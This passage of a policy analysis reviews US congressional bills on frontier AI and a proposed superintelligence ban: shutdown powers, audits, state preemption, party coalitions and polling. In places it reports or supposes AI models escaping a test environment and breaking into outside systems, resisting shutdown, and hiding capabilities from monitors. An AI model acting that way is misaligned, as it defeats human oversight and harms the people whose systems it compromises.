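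### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July 2026. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

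The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

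Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department could act only after it determined that one of these events had occurred. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped, so the company could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The government would reply that the exemption for adversarial testing assumes a "controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs.

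The bill could also fail to cover a superintelligence project because it applies only to technology that a company makes available to others and earns money from. It would not cover a start-up that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, and an established company could argue that an unreleased model was exempt.

The department would, however, have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and every year after that. A willing secretary could use these updates to extend the law to more developers. The secretary still could not forbid development in advance, and the shutdown would be reversible because companies would have to preserve the model's weights. Sanders and Casar's bill would instead have the government supervise the destruction of a superintelligence.

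A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who should be able to order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it would be justified. The bill specifies who could order one, but it is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe an everyday software error as well as an AI rebelling against its developer.

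### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Two more members of each party joined them as sponsors, and the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The duties in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increase with a company's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before releasing it. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Companies with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organization,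 a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model expected to cure many diseases could pass even if the verifier thought it had some chance of causing a disaster. Supporters of a ban, by contrast, think that no benefit could justify a serious chance of human extinction.

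The bill's emergency power comes much closer to a prohibition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to be foreseeable and material, and involve a single incident that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evading human control is one way the model could cause this harm. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so that a company could not move its work to a near-copy.

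The deadlines would make a long suspension a lot of work for the secretary. If the secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March 2028, it would expire by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order. That would require written findings, and a hearing if the company asked for one in time. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July. To keep the model suspended after that, the secretary would have to make a new finding at least every 90 days. A federal court could overturn any final order it considered arbitrary.

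A determined secretary could use this power to block an individual superintelligence project for years. To block the whole industry, the secretary would have to issue separate orders against each company's models and defend each one in court. The secretary could also choose never to issue an order.

Two other clauses make the bill a poor foundation for a ban. The first lets officials raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but never lower them, so the department could not respond if dangerous models came to need less computing power than the threshold. Under the second, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the bill's emergency power. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The second clause would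 prevent officials from doing this again if their reason was imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could still pass a ban later, but its drafters should expressly override this clause.

On 1 December, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) called the FRONTIER Act's requirements "table stakes" and announced a stronger version that would address recursive self-improvement. It would also place evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require companies to report near misses, and let the government pause models whenever a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. The power to pause models matters most for a ban, because officials could act on poor precautions without having to show that disaster was imminent.

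### Cantwell's framework and the Stop Rogue AI Act

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles for a future law. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. No covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. Systems capable of improving themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face heightened review.

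If enacted, Cantwell's principles could become a ban without another vote in Congress. If the standards required proof that a self-improving system would stay under human control, and no company could provide it, no company could release such a system. The ban would be a pause, lasting until somebody solved the problem. It would also depend on the officials who wrote the standards, and a later administration could relax them. To prevent superintelligence from being built, the standards would have to cover training and internal use as well as release. Cantwell's first principle refers to "development and deployment", but her audit requirement concerns release. Whoever drafts the bill will have to settle which stages the standards cover, along with the fines and the effect on state law.

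Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the much narrower Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It calls for national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards would help the victims of a runaway system but would not limit what a laboratory may train.

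The table compares the three bills with the most detailed enforcement provisions. The quarterly figures assume a single violation that lasts 92 days.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk, for emergency orders |
| Authority | Energy Department tests models | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
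| Daily fine | At least $1 million | Up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order | Up to $1 million, or $10 million for defying an order |
| Highest stated fine over a quarter, as a share of OpenAI's revenue | No maximum; the minimum is 0.9% | 18% | 9% |
| Prison | None stated | None stated | Up to 10 years for willfully defying an order |
| State laws | No preemption clause | No preemption clause | Blocks state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

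### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The FRONTIER Act would set one national standard and stop states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects. The AI industry and many Republicans want this displacement of state law, called preemption, in return for accepting federal regulation. A company that has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois separately may prefer a single federal standard, even a fairly demanding one. Without preemption, a federal law would only add to the company's obligations.

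The industry's supporters began by asking for much more. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill, Trahan writes. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to go after states that had passed AI protections.

By June 2026 the proposed terms had changed. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that combined safety duties with a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its preemption clause has no end date but covers only state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The sponsors aimed it at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB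 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States would keep their laws on child safety and how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

The clause blocks states from requiring "certification" or "other approval" before a model is developed, where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, so a state licensing system for superintelligence would probably be invalid. A flat state ban, though stricter, might survive because it involves no disclosure, audit or approval. Companies would argue that Congress meant to stop states from regulating development at all, and a court could agree.

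Granting preemption early would also make a federal ban harder to pass. Preemption is the most valuable concession Congress can offer the industry, so if Democrats exchange it for audits and incident reports in 2027, they will have little left to trade for a ban in 2029. A preemption clause with an expiry date would preserve some of that leverage. Under a three-year clause enacted in March 2027, companies would have to ask Congress for an extension by March 2030, and members could demand something in return.

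### A testing law in early 2027

Hashim expects a testing-and-approval law early in 2027 that would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act and preempt less state law. In this forecast, Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, so a bill needs only four Republican votes, and the scale of their party's defeat makes Republicans more willing to defy Trump. Members also have less reason to fear the AI industry's political spending after its losses. AI companies soften their opposition because they don't want to anger Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029. Trump, who hates losing, may replace the advisers who led the party to defeat and sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

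The Senate arithmetic is sound, but the last step of the argument is close to guesswork, as Hashim partly concedes: "with Trump, nothing is certain". *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute, draws the opposite lesson from the same political situation. Londono expects room only for light rules, since any bill has to survive a veto by an administration that favors light regulation.

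Congress's recent record also suggests caution. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent. Trump signed it in May 2025, less than five months into that Congress, so quick action is possible. But the Senate had already passed a version in 2024, and only two House members voted against the final bill. A law that required approval for the industry's most valuable products would have far more opponents, and in December Trahan was still rewriting the text it would most likely be based on. The House could plausibly pass such a bill by spring, but it seems unlikely to be signed into law by then.

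### Whether testing would lead to a ban

The argument for starting with testing is mostly practical. A ban needs inspectors, secure laboratories and an agreed way to recognize a dangerous system, and the government has too little of any of these. In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A testing program could develop them, and would also produce evidence from government experts, which wavering members of Congress might trust more than warnings from advocates. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, called the bill "only the first step" and stressed the need for legislation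 that could become law.

Drug regulation grew this way. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act dealt mainly with contaminated and mislabeled products. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It also required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. But this took 56 years and two disasters, and it led to licensing, not to a ban on developing new drugs. That history offers little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence within a few years and doubt that humanity would get a second chance after the first disaster.

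Critics of the gradual approach also worry that testing would make developing superintelligence respectable. A company whose model had passed a federal evaluation could present this as government approval, even if the bill set no passing grade. Some supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act already promote it as good for the industry. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, called it "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supports the same bill, but the two groups may want opposite things from later legislation.

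The critics are also concerned about timing. Frazier cites a poll in which half of American adults favored a pause in development after the AI incidents of summer 2026. If Congress responds with a testing law, many members will feel that they have dealt with the issue. Committees will turn to other subjects, and party leaders will be reluctant to spend more floor time on AI. But the political opening can also close if Congress passes nothing. In the previous Congress, a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models lapsed without becoming law.

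Toxic chemicals are a closer comparison, because Congress tried both approaches in one law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 banned one group of industrial chemicals, PCBs, by name. It let the Environmental Protection Agency require tests of other chemicals and restrict any that posed an "unreasonable risk". Manufacturing PCBs became illegal in 1979. The agency then spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would be inadequate. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos still being imported.

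The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test would expose an AI regulator to similar trouble. Officials who wanted to stop a project permanently would have to prove their case model by model, against companies that could describe enormous benefits. This is a good reason to doubt that a testing law would grow into a ban by itself. But Congress could combine the two on the model of the 1976 act, by prohibiting one clearly described thing and having an agency test the rest. Trahan's revised bill would already address recursive self-improvement, so it is a natural place for the narrow ban that Casar wants. Adding it would weaken the bill's main advantage, however, because some Republicans and companies accept testing precisely because it is not a ban.

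## Finding supporters in both parties

The two sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are both progressives. Even if every Senate Democrat voted for it, which is unlikely, the sponsors would need four Republicans to end debate. The most promising Republicans are populists such as Josh Hawley, who distrust large technology companies about as much as Sanders does. But so far they have mostly asked for testing, protection for children and limits on data centers.

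### What populists object to

Sanders objects first to concentrated wealth and power. When he announced the ban, his office quoted him as saying that the future of humanity could not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*, he asks whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel stay up at night worrying about working people, and answers that they are "doing it to get richer and even more powerful". He also worries about people who turn to chatbots instead of each other for emotional support.

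In June 2026, Sanders proposed a public investment fund, to be financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). This proposal is in tension with the ban, because banning those companies' most ambitious product would probably lower their value and so reduce the revenue from the tax.

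Casar puts more weight on loss of control. He complained in September that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck" and said Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control".

Hawley shares the left's concern about jobs. In November 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. He also has a moral objection that Sanders rarely makes. In September 2025, he told the National Conservatism Conference that the AI industry was pursuing a transhumanist project, one that aims to transcend human nature, and that this was incompatible with American ideals about the worth of ordinary people.

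Other Republicans talk more about children. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said in 2025 that a proposed limit on state AI laws would let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Creators matter in Tennessee, where the music industry won a state law in 2024 against AI imitations of artists' voices. Katie Britt of Alabama has cosponsored the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from chatbots.

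Many parents feel strongly about AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, surveyed voters about AI and invited them to comment in their own words. One father wrote that ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen" and convinced her to hate her family. In *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, the institute reports dozens of negative comments and very few positive ones.

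Most of these grievances don't lead naturally to a ban on superintelligence. A senator who fears for children can vote for age limits on chatbots, and one who thinks AI billionaires have too much money can vote to tax them. Neither measure would stop companies from building superintelligence. Fear of losing control supports a ban, but equally a pause that ends once somebody solves the control problem. Hawley's argument about human worth may best support a permanent ban, since it would apply even to a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly. However, his own bill on advanced AI would only require testing.

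### Members who want lighter rules

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in the 119th Congress, leads the free-market Republicans on AI. He often argues that the United States came to dominate the internet because the federal government regulated it lightly in the 1990s, and that the government should regulate AI just as lightly. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, he says that advances in AI bring "enormous productivity gains but also very real downside risks", but his priority is preempting state AI laws.

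Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told the same outlet that she was "normally a states' rights girl" but considered AI interstate commerce, and so a matter for Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also fears that China would overtake the United States during any slowdown, the objection ban supporters hear most often from both parties.

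Some Democrats have resisted much milder measures than a ban. In August 2024, eight House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety plans and a shutdown capability for the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes that no one could yet reliably test for. She and her colleagues also feared it would hurt developers who publish their models openly. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill separately, and Newsom vetoed it.

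At least one of the eight has since changed position. Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, signed the 2024 letter, but in September 2026 he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. That is a considerable change in two years, though he did not call for a ban.

Local interests also influence Democrats. Suhas Subramanyam represents Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. He has sponsored Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, and is founding a caucus for small AI businesses with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican. Solender reports that the caucus wants to start work on a federal framework for AI and give small companies a say in it. A member in this position can favor strict audits of OpenAI and still oppose a law that might shrink the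 whole industry.

Other skeptics dislike the AI companies but do not believe their predictions. Axios notes that some critics see talk of AI doom as another form of hype that makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Members of Congress who agree have little reason to work on banning superintelligence and would rather deal with chatbots, surveillance or electricity bills. The industry's political spending gives wavering members of both parties another reason to keep quiet.

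### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Past votes are the best evidence of what members would do, but neither chamber has voted on a superintelligence ban. The most relevant roll call came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Advocates often cite the vote as proof that Congress will stand up to the AI industry.

The House had passed the moratorium in May as a short clause in a bill of more than 1,000 pages. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would otherwise have voted no.

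Cruz then rewrote the clause for the Senate so that it applied only to states that wanted part of $500 million in federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). This did not satisfy his Republican critics. Some valued their states' AI laws, and some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, as Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

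Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, one of the critics. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. But a law could have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase that companies could have used against almost any strict law. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days and joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium.

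Without Blackburn, Cruz could not save the clause, and he voted for the amendment to remove it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* identifies Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, as the only senator who voted against the amendment. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, so the margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz, for example, kept pushing for preemption afterward.

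Even the senators who led the opposition to the moratorium were not trying to stop AI development, so senators who agreed with them could still oppose a superintelligence ban. Blackburn objected mainly to the timing, saying that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national protections for children and online privacy. Cantwell said that the vote would let Congress write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

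The episode does show that Republicans in Congress will defy the industry when they have allies in their home states. Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators opposed the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas celebrated the result by saying, "This is how you take on big tech!" Public Citizen opposes preemption, and its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest of polls, reports that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, including half of Republicans.

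But the state officials were defending their own power to make laws. A federal ban on superintelligence would not add to that power, so the ban's supporters can't count on the same coalition. If the ban displaced state laws, many of these officials would probably oppose it.

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Sponsoring a bill is weaker evidence of support than voting for it, because a member can sponsor a bill knowing that the leadership will never schedule a vote. But sponsorship does commit the member to a specific text, often one that the president dislikes.

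Republicans have backed several AI safety bills, including Hawley's testing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks. None of these bills would ban superintelligence.

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products posed existential risks. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their testing bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley, the Republican senator most hostile to AI companies, had earlier told Raw Story that the bill was "pretty modest", so he may be open to something stronger. But he still chose to press for this bill when alarm about AI was at its height.

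Hawley went further in November, after the election, urging Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority and including a moratorium on data centers in his proposals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Sanders and Hawley therefore both want to pause data center construction, the closest a prominent Republican senator has come to agreeing with the ban's sponsors. In the House, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill for a data center moratorium had attracted several other Democrats.

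Hawley and Sanders want a moratorium for reasons different enough to make a joint bill difficult. Newsweek presents Hawley's call as a reaction to Republican losses and notes his earlier bill with Blumenthal, which would require data centers to have their own power source to avoid raising other customers' bills. A moratorium meant to protect those customers could end once the companies had built enough power plants. Sanders's version would last until Congress had passed laws on product approval, shared wealth and union jobs, which few Republicans would support.

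Hawley also faces friction within his party. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relays a Politico report that his "populist push" against AI has exposed a split between him and Trump. House Republicans face voters, and often primary challengers, every two years, so they have even more reason to avoid a fight with Trump.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the bill's endorsers

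Signatures on open letters rank third, because signing is easy and most signers have no vote in Congress. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. More than 100,000 people signed it, and Sanders's data center bill quotes its call for a prohibition.

The list of signatories is politically unusual. Besides the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, it includes Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist; Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama. Bannon and Beck may matter more to a ban than the scientists do, because they speak daily to Republican primary voters. In 2025, Bannon used his podcast to campaign against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the proposal failed.

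On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organized the event to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). One of the institute's principles for the movement, that humans must remain in charge of AI, is broad enough for almost anyone to accept.

Someone who supports the Statement might not endorse S. 5493, Sanders and Casar's bill. The Statement's prohibition could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill's would be permanent. Bannon, who said in 2017 that he wanted the "deconstruction of the administrative state", might also object to the bill's new cabinet department and federal charters for companies.

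Some of the bill's endorsers work at AI companies. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was not speaking for the company, thinks the current path will most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Their support may persuade members of Congress that the danger is real, since they are endorsing limits on their own employers, but it is weak evidence of how any member will vote.

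### What voters think of a ban

Most Americans are wary of advanced AI, but their support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, tested this in June 2026 by pairing a ban with two different alternatives. Under the ban, which is really a pause, building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved them safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results.

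When the survey's alternative was no regulation, respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%, and Republicans preferred it by 56% to 24%. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", respondents preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was 42 percentage points lower in this second comparison, falling by 47 points among Democrats and 38 among Republicans. Both supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore cite the survey accurately.

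However, the guardrails option was worded attractively. It included measures to keep AI "from evading human control", which is the main thing ban supporters want. A respondent who believes ordinary safety rules can achieve this has no reason to choose a ban. Many ban supporters think nobody knows how to write such rules, but the question left out that possibility.

The AI Policy Institute found a similar effect with local data centers. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports that 57% would ban a data center built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one built with mandatory safeguards.

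A September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% in favor of the Sanders–Casar bill and 25% opposed, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The question combined the permanent ban with the temporary pause, so the result does not show how many people would support a permanent ban alone.

The consulting firm Bryson Gillette has run two relevant surveys. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, its 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of respondents thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. That includes the 30% who said never, the only respondents who clearly support a permanent ban. Respondents had first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The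 description covered both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some of them more cautious.

In that survey, just under two thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies proved it safe, while nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both. An immediate pause was not among the three most popular approaches for either Democrats or Republicans, but it was for women and for people without a college degree.

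The firm's 2026 survey asked a simpler question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. But people who oppose this work would not necessarily support prison sentences for the employees who do it.

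News organizations, which have less of a stake in the answer, have mostly asked about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters chose careful development of AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about a September 2026 poll, says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

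| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
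| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 64% never or only once safe |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
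| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Caution or speed to stay ahead of China | About 80% caution, 20% speed |

Agree-or-disagree questions produce the most lopsided results. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% agreed, and 8% disagreed, that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them". People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when no downside is mentioned, so this figure probably overstates support for a law. It still suggests that a pause with a clear ending would be easier to defend to voters than a permanent ban.

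Few of these people base their votes on the issue. At most 3% of respondents in the national polls around the 2026 election named AI as their top concern. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. So a senator who votes against a ban will disappoint many constituents but probably lose few votes. This could change before 2028, since 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become more important politically. Sanders wants to speed this up. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said of the next presidential race in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

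Job losses may move more voters than superintelligence will. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 41% of those with jobs were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, including 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A ban on superintelligence would not save his job, because self-driving trucks don't require superintelligence.

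### Where senators stand

Only a few senators have said enough in public to show where they stand. The table covers members of the 119th Congress and is based on the bills they have written and their own statements.

| Position | Senators | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| For a ban | Sanders | Sponsors S. 5493 |
| For mandatory tests or audits | Hawley, Blumenthal, Cantwell | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill; Cantwell's framework |
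| For stronger rules of an unspecified kind | Kelly, Warner | Both call for "guardrails" |
| For light federal rules that displace state laws | Cruz, Lummis | Support preemption |

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Raw Story that the country could not afford a laissez-faire approach to AI. Warner said preemption made sense in the long run, but only with strong guardrails. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Congress first had to decide what it was trying to accomplish, so he fits none of the groups. All three spoke around the middle of 2026, when Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos model from the public. The break-ins that came to light that summer may have changed their minds.

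It is also hard to tell whether Blackburn and Britt would support a ban. Their best-known positions on AI concern children, artists and state laws, and a senator can hold those views without believing that superintelligence is possible. Lummis did not run for re-election in 2026 and will leave the Senate in January.

The table has no row for open opponents of a ban because, without a vote, few senators have had to take a position. Cruz and Lummis would very probably vote no, as would many of the Republicans who have said nothing, given the president's position, and some Democrats. The eight senators in the table are too few to estimate the final vote, but they do show that a ban starts with much less support than mandatory testing, which already has a Republican author.

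Support for a ban in the House is also poorly documented. Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which had nearly 100 members in the 119th Congress. Even if all of them backed his bill, he would need well over 100 more votes to reach a majority of 218. Most of those would have to come from Democrats who now favor testing, audits or a kill switch.

Casar's proposed "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would be a better test of support from the populist right than S. 5493. It could leave out the new department and the federal charters, which conservatives are likely to dislike whatever they think of AI. A populist Republican could then present a vote for it as opposition to Big Tech rather than support for bigger government. The sponsors would still have to decide whether to preempt state laws. Preemption might soften the opposition of senators like Cruz, but it could drive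 away the Republicans who sided with Blackburn in 2025.

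## Getting a bill out of committee and onto the floor

Most bills die in committee without a vote. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, so a ban's prospects depend heavily on which committee receives it. Democrats will hold all the chairs from January 2027. But the two likely to matter most, Maria Cantwell in the Senate and Frank Pallone in the House, have so far talked about regulating the AI industry rather than banning superintelligence.

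### How Congress refers bills

Under Senate rules, the whole text of a bill normally goes to the one committee responsible for its main subject. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the rules, advises on which committee that is. Senators can divide a bill among several committees, usually by unanimous consent, but they rarely do.

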